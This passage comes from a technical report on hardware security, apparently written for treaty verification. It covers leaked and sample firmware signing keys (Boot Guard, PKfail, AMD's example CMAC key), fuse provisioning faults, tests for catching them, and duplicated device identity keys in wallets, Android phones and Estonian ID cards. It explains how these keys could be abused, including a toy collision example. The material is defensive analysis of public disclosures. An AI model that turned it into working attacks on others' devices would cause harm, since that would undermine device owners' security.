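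According to the later review, 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel use keys from the archive. Binarly first concluded that the keys were probably for internal builds, because it found none of them in use on any released device and the start-up module in the archive had a debug flag set. By July 2023, however, it had found one of the leaked keys on devices from Intel and Supermicro.

Binarly had never before seen two manufacturers with the same Boot Guard key, and it suggested that Intel might be generating keys for manufacturers, contrary to Intel's statement. Intel's reference code may instead have included a sample key that several manufacturers failed to replace. This explanation fits the evidence at least as well, and it would also account for the debug flag. Manufacturers made the same mistake with a different set of keys in the case known as PKfail. Binarly has not shown which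 explanation is right.

Supermicro's response shows that a manufacturer's early reassurance may be of little use to customers. On 9 May 2023, Supermicro told ServeTheHome that, based on its review so far, the MSI leak did not affect its products. Two months later, Binarly named Supermicro among the affected companies. Supermicro may have been right about MSI's keys, because the shared key that Binarly describes on Supermicro devices came from the Lenovo archive. But its customers still had machines that accepted a leaked key.

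A PC's brand is therefore a poor guide to whether it is at risk, and its firmware is a better one. Both manifests contain their public keys in uncompressed form, so Binarly can search a firmware file for the public half of a leaked key. The search does not require the private key, and Binarly put only public keys on GitHub. Binarly can find affected models only among the firmware files it has collected, so all its counts are minimums.

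### The debug-unlock key

The MSI archive also contained a key that can unlock a computer for debugging. Intel's chips are locked in normal use, but they also have an Orange state, in which the computer maker can debug its own parts of the system, and a Red state, in which Intel can debug everything. To put a chip into the Orange state, the maker presents a token signed with its private key. Anyone with Orange access can control the running main processor over USB.

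On the platforms that use it, the same key also protects the boot policy manifest and the firmware for two helper processors, which manage power and sensors. In slides for a 2025 security conference, Matrosov and Pagani call it more powerful than a Boot Guard key for this reason. Anyone with the key could change the firmware and also watch or alter what the machine does afterwards.

Binarly found the private key in ASUS source code as well as in the MSI archive. It found traces of the key on devices from HP, Lenovo, AOPEN, CompuLab and Star Labs, and later put the total at 14 models.

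It is uncertain whether the key would unlock a retail computer. Binarly thinks it may be left over from pre-production work. Manufacturers' build systems probably block such keys from production firmware, and production chips ought to reject them. But the key reached 14 models from several companies, so the build systems evidently did not keep it out everywhere. Binarly's file comparisons show that manufacturers shared the key widely, but Binarly does not report having used it to unlock a retail machine.

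### Clevo's update package

Clevo builds laptops that other companies sell under their own names, and supplies the firmware for them. It exposed its own Boot Guard keys by publishing an update package, about 400 megabytes when unpacked, that contained firmware, user manuals and some of Clevo's internal tools. One of the tools had two private keys inside it, one for the key manifest and one for the boot policy manifest. The package also contained both keys as unencrypted files.

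A user of Win-Raid, an online firmware forum, noticed the keys. Thierry Laurion told Binarly about them, and Binarly found that the private keys matched public keys in its collection of firmware. The public record of what followed comes from Binarly and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps companies and researchers handle security flaws. Binarly published several posts, beginning with *Clevo Boot Guard Keys Leaked in Update Package* (Pagani, 2025), and CERT/CC published note VU#538470, *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025).

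| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Laurion reports the keys to Binarly |
| 20 March | Binarly publishes its first post |
| 26 March | CERT/CC notifies Intel, Insyde, Gigabyte and ADATA |
| 24 June | CERT/CC notifies Clevo |
| 22 July | CERT/CC notifies 20 other organisations |
| 13 October | CERT/CC publishes its note |

CERT/CC's record shows that Clevo was notified three months after Intel, but CERT/CC does not explain why. Clevo may have learned of the problem earlier, since Binarly's post was already public.

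Binarly found the keys in 15 firmware images released between March 2023 and February 2025. Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* lists twelve images for eight Gigabyte laptop models, one for a laptop from ADATA's XPG brand, and two named only "NoteBook", although Matrosov and Pagani attribute all 15 to Gigabyte. Eleven of the 15 were the latest version available when Binarly checked, so owners of those devices who had installed every update still had firmware that depended on a leaked key.

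More models may be affected, because Clevo's laptops are sold under many brands. CERT/CC asked 25 organisations about their products and lists seven, including Intel and Insyde, as "not affected". It lists the other 18 as "unknown", including Clevo, Gigabyte and ADATA, none of which had supplied a statement. CERT/CC reports that Clevo has apparently withdrawn the package but has announced no fix. People who already have the keys can still share them.

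### What an attacker still needs

An attacker who has the private keys still has to write to the flash chip that stores the firmware to take over a computer. According to CERT/CC, the attacker could do this through physical access to the machine or a software update mechanism with high privileges. Kaspersky points out that a remote attacker would need administrator rights and would have to run firmware-update programs that a company's security staff could notice or block. Some PCs also have BIOS Guard, which Intel designed to restrict who can change the firmware in flash.

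These obstacles protect the owner of a computer from other people. They would do little against a Prover, who owns the machines.

The leaks also left part of Boot Guard intact. Binarly's inventories do not include the key Intel uses to sign the start-up module. If that key had leaked, an attacker could have tried to replace the program that does the checking, and the damage would have spread beyond a few manufacturers. Intel (2024) confirms that its developers write the module and that the processor's microcode authenticates it. However, the leaks may still have affected other Intel code. The Lenovo archive contained a private key for the firmware of Intel's sensor processor, and Binarly believes that this key signs code Intel wrote.

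Binarly's reports describe leaked keys for firmware and debugging, but none for ordinary Windows programs. Some warnings at the time went beyond this evidence. Tom's Hardware, for example, said attackers could sign fake MSI apps that would look genuine to antivirus software.

Measured boot could expose firmware signed with a stolen key, because Intel's module is still trustworthy. This works only if the manufacturer enabled measured boot before burning the fuses and someone checks the recorded measurements.

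None of the public accounts from Binarly, CERT/CC or Kaspersky describes an attack that used the leaked keys. Binarly compared the firmware on MSI's website with earlier releases and concluded that the thieves had not planted malicious code in it. This is good evidence that MSI's official downloads were safe, but it cannot rule out an attack on a particular target. Malicious firmware is hard to detect because it starts before the operating system and can hide from security software. Some attackers have the skill to write malware that works at this level, and BleepingComputer names CosmicStrand and BlackLotus as earlier examples.

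Tenable's database entry on the Clevo leak, *CVE-2025-11577* (2025, last updated April 2026), rates its severity at 7.6 out of 10. The entry's EPSS score, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, is 0.00017, or about 1 in 6,000. That is reassuring for the average laptop owner. It is much less informative about a state with a specific reason to use the keys, because the estimate is based on observed attacks.

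### Devices that remain affected

Every computer whose fuses contain the hash of a leaked key-manifest key will remain affected for as long as it is in use. The table gives Binarly's latest counts for the three Boot Guard key leaks.

| Leak | How the keys got out | Boot Guard keys | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo, 2022 | Upload to GitHub | 5 | 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel |
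| MSI, 2023 | Ransomware theft | 4 | 116 MSI products |
| Clevo, 2025 | Public update package | 2 | 15 firmware images, mostly for Gigabyte laptops |

Matrosov and Pagani also found that the share of newly released firmware using leaked keys peaked around 2023, but manufacturers were still releasing some in 2025, even excluding Clevo's firmware. A PC that accepts only one key-manifest key will reject an update signed with any other, so if that key leaks, the manufacturer still has to use it to sign security fixes.

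## Devices shipped with test keys or unfinished fuse settings

In the MSI and Clevo cases, private keys leaked from the companies that used them. A device can also be insecure from the day it ships if its maker left a supplier's sample key in place or never finished setting the fuses. The maker has no break-in to discover, and the device works normally. Researchers have found these faults in laptops, servers, cash machines and processors.

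### PKfail

UEFI Secure Boot takes over roughly where Boot Guard stops and checks the programs that the firmware starts, such as the operating system's bootloader. The firmware keeps one list of signatures it accepts and another of signatures it rejects. Changing either list requires a signature from a Key Exchange Key, and changing the Key Exchange Keys requires a signature from the Platform Key. Anyone with the private half of the Platform Key can therefore make the computer accept any bootloader.

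The computer maker should generate its own Platform Key and keep the private half in an HSM. But many makers adapt firmware from a supplier, and one of the largest suppliers, American Megatrends International (AMI), put a sample Platform Key in its reference code. The key's certificate lists the issuer as "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) reports that hundreds of products were sold with a sample key still in place.

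The label did not help because no software acted on it. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* notes that nothing automatically keeps such a key out of a finished product, and that the firmware compares signatures only with the keys in its own database. Expiry dates made no difference either. One sample key's certificate expired in November 2021, yet Binarly found the key in firmware released in June 2024.

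Binarly searched its firmware collection for sample keys, then opened a free website where anyone could upload a firmware file for checking. The table gives the results.

| Source of the firmware | Images checked | Images with an untrusted Platform Key |
|---|---|---|
| Binarly's collection, July 2024 | About 80,000 | More than 10% |
| Images in that collection from the previous four years | Not stated | 8% |
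| Public scanner, September 2024 | 10,095 | 791 (7.8%) |
| Public scanner, October 2025 | 13,125 | 1,380 (10.5%) |

The faulty images in Binarly's collection date from May 2012 to June 2024 and belong to almost 850 device models from Acer, Dell, HP, Intel, Lenovo and other well-known makers. They contain 22 sample keys, one of which appeared in 483 products.

*PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) gives the September scanner result as 8.5%, apparently because Binarly divided the 791 faulty images by the 9,304 clean ones instead of by the total. The share was higher a year later because 589 of the 3,030 images that users added in between (19%) had an untrusted key. Users choose what to upload and may have picked devices they already suspected, so the increase does not show that the fault was spreading. Binarly's own collection is a better guide to how common the fault was, although it isn't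 a random sample either.

The scanner found the fault in more than ordinary PCs. Pagani lists enterprise servers, medical devices, cash machines, shop payment terminals, games consoles and voting machines, but does not say how many of each. The scanner also found sample keys from other sources. A key that the firmware company Insyde generated in 2011 appeared in 61 firmware images, some of them for devices still on the market.

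One of these sample keys is known to be public, though most are not. Matrosov and Pagani, in *PKfail*, a set of conference slides, date its exposure to January 2023, when a repository of source code from AMI and from AAEON, a company that designs computers for other brands, appeared on GitHub. The repository included the private half of a Platform Key in an encrypted file with a password of only four characters. The owner deleted the repository in May, and AMI had the remaining copies removed in June. More than a year later, Binarly reported that the files had included a private Platform Key, and it says it was the first to do so.

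In the September scanner results, 230 images contained this leaked key, more than any other key. Devices running those images are open to attack by anyone who kept a copy of the leaked files. The risk to the other devices is harder to judge because AMI shared its test keys with business partners, so an unknown number of people may have the private keys.

An attacker also needs administrator rights on the computer. heise online's *UEFI Secure Boot* concludes that the fault poses no particularly serious risk for most PCs. It notes that anyone with physical access can turn Secure Boot off if the machine has no setup password, and that the Platform Key is not used to check the firmware's own signature. This assessment is fair for home users, but for an organisation that relies on Secure Boot to keep intruders from hiding beneath the operating system, the fault removes that protection while the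 settings screen still shows Secure Boot as on.

In the treaty setting, the Prover owns the computers and can normally install its own Platform Key, so a sample key gives it little extra. PKfail is more useful as a measure of how often an industry with experienced engineers failed at the simple task of replacing a clearly labelled sample key.

### Why the warnings did not work

A vulnerability record described the fault in 2016, long before Binarly named it, and reviewers at the German computer magazine *c't* noticed test keys in mini PCs some months before Binarly's report. In Binarly's collection, the number of faulty images kept rising after the 2016 record, fell from 2017 to 2020, and then rose again, and Binarly suggests that the industry had forgotten about the problem.

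In 2019 the Linux Vendor Firmware Service, which distributes firmware updates, began searching files for the phrases "DO NOT TRUST" and "DO NOT SHIP", which some suppliers use to mark test keys. The search misses keys inside compressed parts of a file. It also misses keys marked with other words, such as a sample key from the firmware company Phoenix whose certificate says only "Phoenix PK Example".

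The second round of publicity had more effect than the first. Matrosov and Pagani found that faulty releases fell sharply after July 2024, and by October 2025 they had detected almost no new firmware with the fault that year. The 2016 record had described the same weakness, so the improvement was probably due to the free scanner, the list of named products and the working demonstration.

Machines already in use keep the old Platform Key until someone changes it. Unlike a fused hash, the key is stored in rewritable memory, so a firmware update can replace it. Microsoft and its partners also released a tool that replaces the key.

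Repair may be impossible if a maker has burned the test key into fuses. Binarly found a possible example in the baseboard management controller of some Supermicro servers. Administrators use this small processor to control the server remotely. Its bootloader is signed with a key labelled "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST". If the controller accepts that signature, the matching public key is probably in its one-time-programmable memory.

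Supermicro rejected the finding. It said the private key had not leaked, the test key had the same protection as a production key, and additional code in the chip checked the whole image with production keys only. Matrosov and Pagani accept that the key had not leaked and think the additional check is possible. They doubt that the two keys had equal protection, because the production certificate is valid for a shorter time and its issuer's name suggests an HSM. When they checked again in 2025, the latest firmware still used the test key.

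A test label does not always mean a device is vulnerable. Matrosov and Pagani also found a debug certificate on a piece of Intel security code in devices released between 2019 and December 2024. They compared the debug version with the closest normal version and found no difference that would help an attacker.

### The example key in AMD processors

AMD made a similar mistake in its processors. AMD signs each update to its microcode, which controls how a processor carries out instructions, so that the processor will reject changes from anyone else. Google researchers showed they could make updates that AMD processors accepted, without obtaining AMD's private key.

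*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post to a security mailing list, quotes Google's explanation of the flaw. AMD's processors stored a short value computed from AMD's public key, much as other chips store a hash. But AMD computed it with AES-CMAC, a function for authenticating messages between parties who share a secret key, and used the same function on the contents of each microcode update. CMAC is only safe while its key is secret, but every processor needed the same key to do the check.

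A toy version shows why. Start from zero. For each number in the file, add it to the running value, multiply by the key, and keep the remainder after division by 33. With the key 5, a file that consists of 12 and 7 gives the result 5:

12 × 5 mod 33 = 27

(27 + 7) × 5 mod 33 = 5

Suppose an attacker changes the 12 to 14. The attacker knows the key, so they can work out that the running value is now 4 instead of 27, and that changing the 7 to 30 will make up the difference:

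14 × 5 mod 33 = 4

(4 + 30) × 5 mod 33 = 5

The two files differ but give the same result, so a signature on one is valid for the other. A proper hash function such as SHA-256 has no key, and knowing its intermediate values does not make this kind of correction practical.

The key in AMD's processors was an example key from a NIST publication on CMAC. Google's team noticed this in an old Zen 1 processor and found that AMD had used the same key until at least Zen 4. With the key, they could produce their own public keys that matched AMD's stored value.

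Matrosov and Pagani name the example key as the root cause, while Google blames the use of CMAC as a hash function. Google's explanation is more convincing because even with a random key, AMD would have had to put the same secret into every processor, and extracting it from one would have broken the protection on all of them. Because AMD used a published key, attackers did not have to extract it. In a later message in the thread *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), Solar Designer suggests that AMD's designers did not realise the key had to be secret, in which case a well-tested example would have seemed a sensible choice.

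Google reported the flaw to AMD in September 2024, and AMD sent its customers a fix in December. ASUS revealed the flaw's existence early, in January 2025, by mentioning the fix on a download page. Google and AMD published a joint disclosure on 3 February, and Google released the full details on 5 March.

AMD warns that an attacker with administrator rights could load malicious microcode and defeat SEV-SNP, which protects a customer's virtual machine from the server's operator. AMD lists affected server processors from the EPYC 7001 series to the EPYC 9005 series, which was added in April 2025. Ryzen processors for PCs also have the flaw. MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) repeats AMD's statement that it had received no reports of attacks.

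The faulty check is in the processor's read-only memory, so AMD could not remove it from existing chips. AMD's fix changes the checking routine to use a secure hash function. A second update, to the chip's security processor, ensures the new routine is in place before the main processor cores can try to load a malicious update.

A customer or other remote party can use SEV-SNP's attestation report to confirm that a server has the fix, and can reject reports that show an older version. But comparing reports could not have revealed the flaw before Google found it, because every processor followed the same design.

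### Intel machines left in manufacturing mode

A manufacturer can also have the right keys but fail to finish provisioning. If it forgets to end manufacturing mode on an Intel PC, Boot Guard's settings stay in rewritable memory and the fuses stay blank.

In 2018 the Russian security company Positive Technologies reported that Apple had shipped laptops with Intel's Management Engine (ME) still in manufacturing mode. Its researcher Maxim Goryachy said an attacker with administrator rights could install an older, vulnerable version of the ME firmware and use it to take over the computer undetected. Apple fixed the fault in macOS High Sierra 10.13.5. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel ME's Undocumented Manufacturing Mode Suggests CPU Hacking Risks*, Positive Technologies did not find the fault in Lenovo's Yoga and ThinkPad laptops.

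Open fuses are more dangerous than a missing firmware check, because an intruder can burn them. Tom's Hardware reports that Positive Technologies warned attackers could set their own Boot Guard values. The computer would then permanently accept the attacker's firmware, and the manufacturer could not write its own key hash to the fuses.

Owners had little chance of noticing that the mode was still open. Intel had not publicly documented it, the tools for closing it were not officially available, and Chipsec, a common program for finding firmware configuration errors, could not detect it at the time. The finding shows that a large and careful manufacturer missed the step, but not how often other manufacturers did.

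### AMD's Platform Secure Boot left off

AMD's counterpart to Boot Guard is Platform Secure Boot. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), AMD ships its processors with the feature off and its fuses blank, and the computer maker can turn it on permanently by burning the fuses. If the maker builds its firmware with the feature enabled, the computer burns the fuses automatically the first time it starts.

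IOActive's *Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot* (2024) describes a test of computers from several major brands, almost none of which had the feature enabled. The firmware on the faulty machines also lacked the signing key and signature that the check needs, so IOActive suspects that the makers disabled the feature when they built the firmware, rather than forgetting to enable it on the production line.

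The makers' replies support this. Acer said the feature was optional and that it did not consider its absence a vulnerability. Lenovo said it had made the feature standard on consumer laptops in 2022 and that turning it on in older machines could cause problems for their owners. Huawei had no plans to change its older AMD laptops and asked IOActive not to publish the finding.

Some makers have a good reason to leave the fuses blank. Burning them to enable Platform Secure Boot (PSB) prevents owners from moving the processor to another brand's board or installing their own firmware. *PSB Status*, a small volunteer list that mkopec keeps for buyers who care about this, shows PSB on in four models and off in eight, including the Steam Deck and the Framework 13 laptop.

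IOActive also found a third possible outcome. One fuse turns the feature on and another locks the settings. If someone burns the lock fuse while the first fuse is still blank, the feature is permanently off. An inspector who checked only whether the settings were locked would pass that machine.

An unset fuse leaves some of the chip's protections intact. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* notes that SEV-SNP's guarantees are the same with Platform Secure Boot on or off, because SEV-SNP treats the start-up firmware as hostile either way. Whether an unset fuse matters to a remote party therefore depends on what the attestation scheme assumes.

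The public evidence on fuses is much thinner than the evidence on test keys, because anyone can download thousands of firmware files and search them for a key, but reading a fuse normally requires having the machine. Binarly's *Missing Mitigations* (2025), the newest large survey, covers related settings rather than fuses. It examined 5,477 recent firmware images and found that the vast majority lacked even basic software defences, such as a check for overwritten memory. The open-source reference code that much PC firmware builds on leaves most of these defences off by default, at least for Intel and AMD processors, so each maker has to turn them on and test them.

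### Why ordinary product tests miss these faults

The table shows how three simplified devices respond to different firmware. The first has its maker's own key and a working firmware check, the second still has a leaked test key, and the third never had its check turned on. All three work, so they would normally pass a product test.

| Device | Maker's firmware | Firmware signed with the leaked test key | Unsigned firmware |
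|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly set up | Starts | Does not start | Does not start |
| Test key still in place | Starts | Starts | Does not start |
| Check never turned on | Starts | Starts | Starts |

The factory can test a screen, a memory chip or a network port with only the maker's firmware, so it sees only the results in the first column. Testing with unsigned firmware as well would reveal the fault in the third device but not the one in the second.

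If a maker burns the wrong key hash with the check on, the computer will not start and the factory or the customer will complain, but nobody complains if the maker leaves the check off. A company that learns from failed units and customer returns will therefore become cautious about turning security on and will get little warning when it is off.

Enabling Boot Guard after a laptop has shipped is also risky. *Fusing in the Wild* (Kopeć, 2026) describes how the firmware company 3mdeb did this through an update to laptops that customers already owned. The change was irreversible, and an error could have left a whole fleet of machines unrecoverable. This risk makes Lenovo's reluctance to change its older laptops easier to understand.

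Responsibility for a key is also spread across several companies. AMI could expect the computer's designer to replace its sample key, the designer could leave that to the brand owner, and the brand owner could assume that the firmware already contained a production key. Each company could test its own work thoroughly without anyone checking that the key had been replaced.

### Checks that would catch them

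The most direct check is to read the fuses back after the last production step and compare every value with the design. *Host Security ID Specification* (Hughes, Limonciello and colleagues) defines public tests that do part of this on finished PCs. Each PC receives a level from 0 to 4, and to reach a level it must pass all the tests at that level that apply to it. The table lists the tests relevant to the faults described here.

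| What the test examines | It fails if | Level that requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Key | The key is a known test key | 1 |
| Intel management engine | Manufacturing mode is still on | 1 |
| Protective fuses | The fuses are blank | 1 |
| Boot Guard key | The private half is known to have leaked | 1 |
| Debug access | The chip is unlocked for debugging | 2 |
| Boot Guard fuses | The settings are not locked | 2 |
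| Boot Guard policy | The computer continues after a failed check | 3 |

The last test covers an easily overlooked setting that can let the computer start after showing a warning, even when Boot Guard is on and uses the right key.

These tests run on the computer being tested, so a dishonest owner could alter the results. The results can also be wrong without any tampering. 3mdeb (2025) found that the Intel tests read status values from the management engine, and that the layout of those values changes between versions. If the owner has disabled the engine, the tests can report that Boot Guard is off when it is working. A factory can avoid some of these problems by reading the fuses through its own test equipment before it closes the port.

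Attestation lets someone outside the factory check the settings if the signed report covers the lifecycle state, the debug setting and the security fuses. Hughes and colleagues reserve level 5 for this kind of attestation but have not yet written tests for it, so no PC can reach that level.

The signed values need to be compared with reliable reference values. If Example Chips takes its reference values from the first thousand chips off the line, and all of them have debugging enabled by mistake, every later chip with the same mistake will match. The reference values should come from the written design, and someone should compare them with a real chip before production starts.

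Hughes and colleagues describe PCs whose firmware never fills in some of the registers that hold the measured-boot record. An intruder on such a PC could write false values to the empty registers and convince a remote party that a different operating system was running. An attestation check should therefore treat a missing value as a failure.

Detecting that other companies also have a correctly stored key requires comparing products from different companies, because neither fuse readings nor attestation will reveal it. Binarly recognised AMI's keys partly because the same Platform Key appeared in devices from unrelated companies, which could not have happened if each had generated its own. A maker that checked only its own products would have seen nothing odd, since many companies deliberately use one key for several models.

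Matrosov and Pagani counted the different Platform Keys in each company's firmware from 2021 to 2025 and found 178 for Lenovo, 28 for Dell and 3 for HP. Fewer keys are easier to guard, so a small number is not a fault in itself, but a key that appears under two companies' names is a warning sign.

The comparison needs only public keys or their hashes, so competitors could take part without revealing secrets. It should also include sample keys from reference code and worked examples from published standards. AMD could have caught its mistake by checking the CMAC key against NIST's publication. Outsiders could not have caught it by searching downloaded firmware, because the key was inside the processor.

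The remaining check is to give the device firmware that it must refuse. A tester can try an unsigned image, an image signed with the supplier's test key, and an old version that the maker has withdrawn. This tests the device's behaviour directly, so it can find faults in the code that checks firmware as well as in the settings.

IOActive tested a Lenovo ThinkPad P16s that had Platform Secure Boot on and the correct fuse settings. Lenovo's firmware checked its later stages against a list of hashes, but the list omitted one section. IOActive replaced a program in that section, and the laptop ran the replacement. Lenovo has since published updates. Reading the fuses would not have revealed the error. Testing whether the laptop refused altered firmware would have revealed it only if the tester had altered that section, so such tests have to cover every part of the firmware that the computer runs.

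In its 2025 survey, Binarly found that some firmware modules included a check for overwritten memory, but the function that should have stopped the program when the check failed did nothing, so the program continued. An inspector who only confirmed that the check was present would have missed this flaw, which a test that triggered the check would have revealed immediately.

Refusal tests take time because each attempt needs a restart, so a maker may prefer to run them on samples. Sampling is reasonable for firmware faults, since every unit of a model has the same firmware. But fuses can differ between units, so the factory still has to read them back on every device.

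## Device identity keys that were copied, duplicated or stolen

A factory can confirm that every setting on a chip is right without knowing whether someone has a copy of the chip's identity key. The chip works normally and its attestation reports look the same either way. Copied or stolen identity keys have turned up in several industries, and the damage depended mainly on how many devices shared each key.

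### What a thief can do with one key

An identity key works on any computer that has a copy of it. A thief could copy one chip's key to a thousand computers, and each would answer challenges as if it were the chip. The only limit is the number of devices that remote parties will accept under one key.

Suppose Example Chips sells a million accelerators. It could give all of them the same key, each batch of 100,000 its own key, or each chip its own key. The table shows what happens in each case if a thief obtains one key.

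| Design | Keys in use | Genuine chips with the stolen key | Is a second device with that key suspicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for the product line | 1 | 1,000,000 | No |
| One key per batch | 10 | 100,000 | No |
| One key per chip | 1,000,000 | 1 | Yes |

If remote parties stop accepting a stolen key, every genuine chip that shares it can no longer prove what it is. Sharing a key also makes the theft harder to notice. If 100,000 chips share a key, 500 false devices increase the number of devices using it by only half a percent. If each chip had its own key, a remote party that recorded which device used each key would notice a second device using the same one, and a thief who wanted 500 false devices would need 500 stolen keys.

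A list of keys already seen does not expose a copied key if the genuine chip never answers. An owner who had obtained the key from their own chip could have software answer in its place and use the chip for something else, and the remote party would still see each key only once. A Prover is well placed to do this because it owns the chips.

A stolen CA key is worse under all three designs, because the thief can give each of the 500 false devices its own certified key, and a search for duplicates then finds nothing. Counting the certificates might reveal the fraud. If Example Chips made a million chips and remote parties have seen 1,000,500 device certificates, at least 500 are false, but the count can't be used to identify which ones.

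### Keystone's single key

Keystone makes hardware wallets, small devices that store the keys to their owners' cryptocurrency. It wrote one verification key into every wallet so that buyers could check for counterfeits. The buyer opens a page on Keystone's website and scans a QR code with the wallet. The QR code contains a short encrypted code, which the wallet decrypts with the verification key and displays. If the buyer types the right code into the page, the wallet has the key.

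The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) reports that an attacker used a flaw in a third-party monitoring tool to get into Keystone's website and took the device verification key, along with 25,964 customer records. Keystone discovered the intrusion on 20 October 2026 and announced the loss of the key six days later. Anyone with the key can now build a counterfeit wallet that passes Keystone's verification check.

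The wallets store the key in write-once memory, and their firmware rejects a second key, so Keystone cannot replace the key in wallets it has already made. It will destroy 18,835 unsold wallets and put a new key in future ones. If those also all share one key, another theft would have the same effect.

Wallets already sold still have the old key. They probably outnumber unsold ones, since the stolen records cover only purchases from Keystone's own website between 2024 and 2026. The danger is that a counterfeit wallet could steal whatever its buyer puts in it. The theft does not endanger money in a genuine wallet, because the key is not used to create the owner's other keys or sign transactions. As of 27 October, Keystone had not reported any counterfeits or thefts.

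Keystone told owners that a wallet delivered before 20 October is genuine if it passes the check, and that anyone who received one with the old key after that date should contact the company before using it. But 20 October is when Keystone discovered the intrusion. As The Hacker News points out, the company has not said when the attacker first got in, so a counterfeit could have reached a customer before that date.

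Keystone has not said where it stored the key either. If the check uses public-key encryption, the website needed only the public key, and the private key could have stayed in an HSM. If the same secret encrypts and decrypts the code, the company had to keep a copy the website could use, and that copy was exposed to theft for as long as the wallets were on sale.

### Android's batch keys

Android phones use attestation to show a bank or other service that a cryptographic key is inside the phone's secure hardware and that the phone is running approved software. If each phone signed with its own permanent key, any two services could compare signatures and recognise the same customer. Android's designers therefore required phone makers to use each attestation key in many phones. Under the compatibility rules in the Android Open Source Project's *Keys and Credentials*, a maker can comply by using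 one key for a given version of a product until it has made at least 100,000 units, and may then use a different key for each 100,000.

Google (2019) states that any device sold with Android 8.0 or later had to receive a batch key from Google during manufacture. Google generated these private keys and sent them to the phone makers' production lines, where many people and machines could mishandle them.

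*Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide from A-SIT Plus, a company that makes software for checking attestations, explains how attestation keys have usually leaked. The key and its certificates come in a package called a keybox. A careful maker encrypts the keybox for one particular phone, so a copy is useless anywhere else. But development tools also accept unencrypted keyboxes for testing, and some makers or their suppliers used these in phones that went on sale. Anyone who obtained such a file could use the key on other devices.

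Google forbids unencrypted keyboxes in production phones, but A-SIT Plus notes that fully automated checks for them are not practical, so Google has to rely partly on makers' assurances and on audits. A phone with an unencrypted keybox works perfectly, as does a PC with a sample Platform Key, so normal use doesn't reveal the problem to the maker.

Google publishes a list of certificates that services should no longer accept, with the reason for each entry. It introduced the list because the standard method, in which each certificate contains the address of a revocation list, was not flexible enough. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to check every key in the certificate chain against the list. A service that skips this step will keep accepting a leaked key.

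When Google revokes a batch key, honest owners of phones from that batch also fail the check, which could affect 100,000 people or more. If Google waits, anyone with the key can keep using it. A-SIT Plus says Google weighs the number of affected phones and often acts quickly once a key is in wide use.

People buy and sell leaked keyboxes. Informal reports from people who modify phones suggest that Google usually revokes a traded key within days or a couple of weeks after it becomes widely visible, and many sellers offer keys that no longer work. These reports cover only keys that people trade openly. Someone who used a leaked key rarely and told nobody would be much harder to detect, because the key's normal traffic already comes from a whole batch of phones.

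A-SIT Plus thinks the leaks have surprisingly little effect on most services. A criminal would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys to defraud thousands of bank customers, and phishing is cheaper. Leaked keys are most useful to someone who controls the device and can limit how often each key appears, such as a hobbyist who wants a modified phone to pass as an unmodified one. That is reassuring for banks, but a Prover has the same advantages as the hobbyist and far more resources.

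Google's long-term answer was to stop sending out private keys. The design document from Android Open Source Project sets the goal that nobody outside the phone's secure components should manage a private key. The new system, called Remote Key Provisioning, works as follows:

1. In the factory, the phone's secure hardware derives a device key pair from its unique device secret. The maker registers the public half with Google, or gives Google another way to recognise it.
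2. Once the phone is in use, the secure hardware generates a supply of attestation keys and signs a certificate request with the device key.
3. Google's server checks that signature and returns certificates for the attestation keys.
4. The phone assigns a different attestation key to each app, so two services cannot use the keys to recognise the same phone.

This gives Google unique keys without giving every service a permanent way to track the phone. The certificates are also short-lived. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) states that the keys currently change every 14 days and that the server can stop supplying a compromised phone. Google therefore no longer has to cut off 100,000 other phones to deal with one leak.

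As with Caliptra, the factory has to submit the right public keys, or Google's server will keep renewing certificates for a false device. Google has outside auditors examine the server's operation, but these audits cannot show that each registered key came from a real chip. Privacy also depends on Google, which says in its paper that the server keeps no lasting record of the certificates it signs.

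Android's move from factory-installed keys to remote provisioning has taken several years. Google (2022) made remote provisioning optional in Android 12 and planned to require it in Android 13, while A-SIT Plus names Android 15 as the version that requires it. Google's August 2026 paper calls factory-installed keys a legacy method, but phones that already have them still rely on them.

According to Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*, Google also introduced a replacement root certificate in February 2026, and phones with remote provisioning have used it exclusively since 10 April. A service that has not installed the new root will reject those phones, even though nothing is wrong with them. For services that need high assurance, A-SIT Plus suggests preferring or requiring remote provisioning. It also warns against assuming that every older key has leaked,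 since many makers encrypted their keyboxes properly.

### Estonia's identity cards

Estonia's identity card contains private keys that citizens use to log in to online services, sign documents and vote. A signature made with the card is legally binding, so each private key should exist in only one place. The state's contract with the manufacturer, Gemalto, required each card's chip to generate its own keys and never release the private ones.

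Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, showed that Gemalto had generated some of the keys for Estonian ID cards outside the chip. In several cases it had also put the same private key into cards belonging to different people, who could therefore impersonate each other.

The fault arose when people renewed older cards at police service points, where Gemalto had set up the machines to import keys instead of having the chip generate them. According to Privacy International's *ID systems analysed*, a Gemalto-operated server generated the keys and sent them to the cards over the internet, and a separate software bug copied one key to several cards.

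Gemalto probably wanted to save time. An RSA key needs two large prime numbers, and a chip finds them by testing random numbers, which can take minutes on a small card. In Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*, Arne Ansper of Cybernetica, the Estonian company that investigated the fault for the state, suggests that Gemalto generated the keys on a faster computer to shorten the wait for customers. Gemalto denied breaking the rules.

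Cybernetica and University of Tartu researchers found 74,581 cards with keys from outside the chip. The cards that shared a private key were a much smaller group. ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, an official notice from 2018, gives the details:

| | Affected cards |
|---|---|
| Identity cards issued | 2011 to 16 October 2014 |
| Residence cards issued | 2011 to 17 December 2014 |
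| Renewed at police service points | July 2012 to July 2017 |
| Still valid at the time of the notice | About 12,500 |
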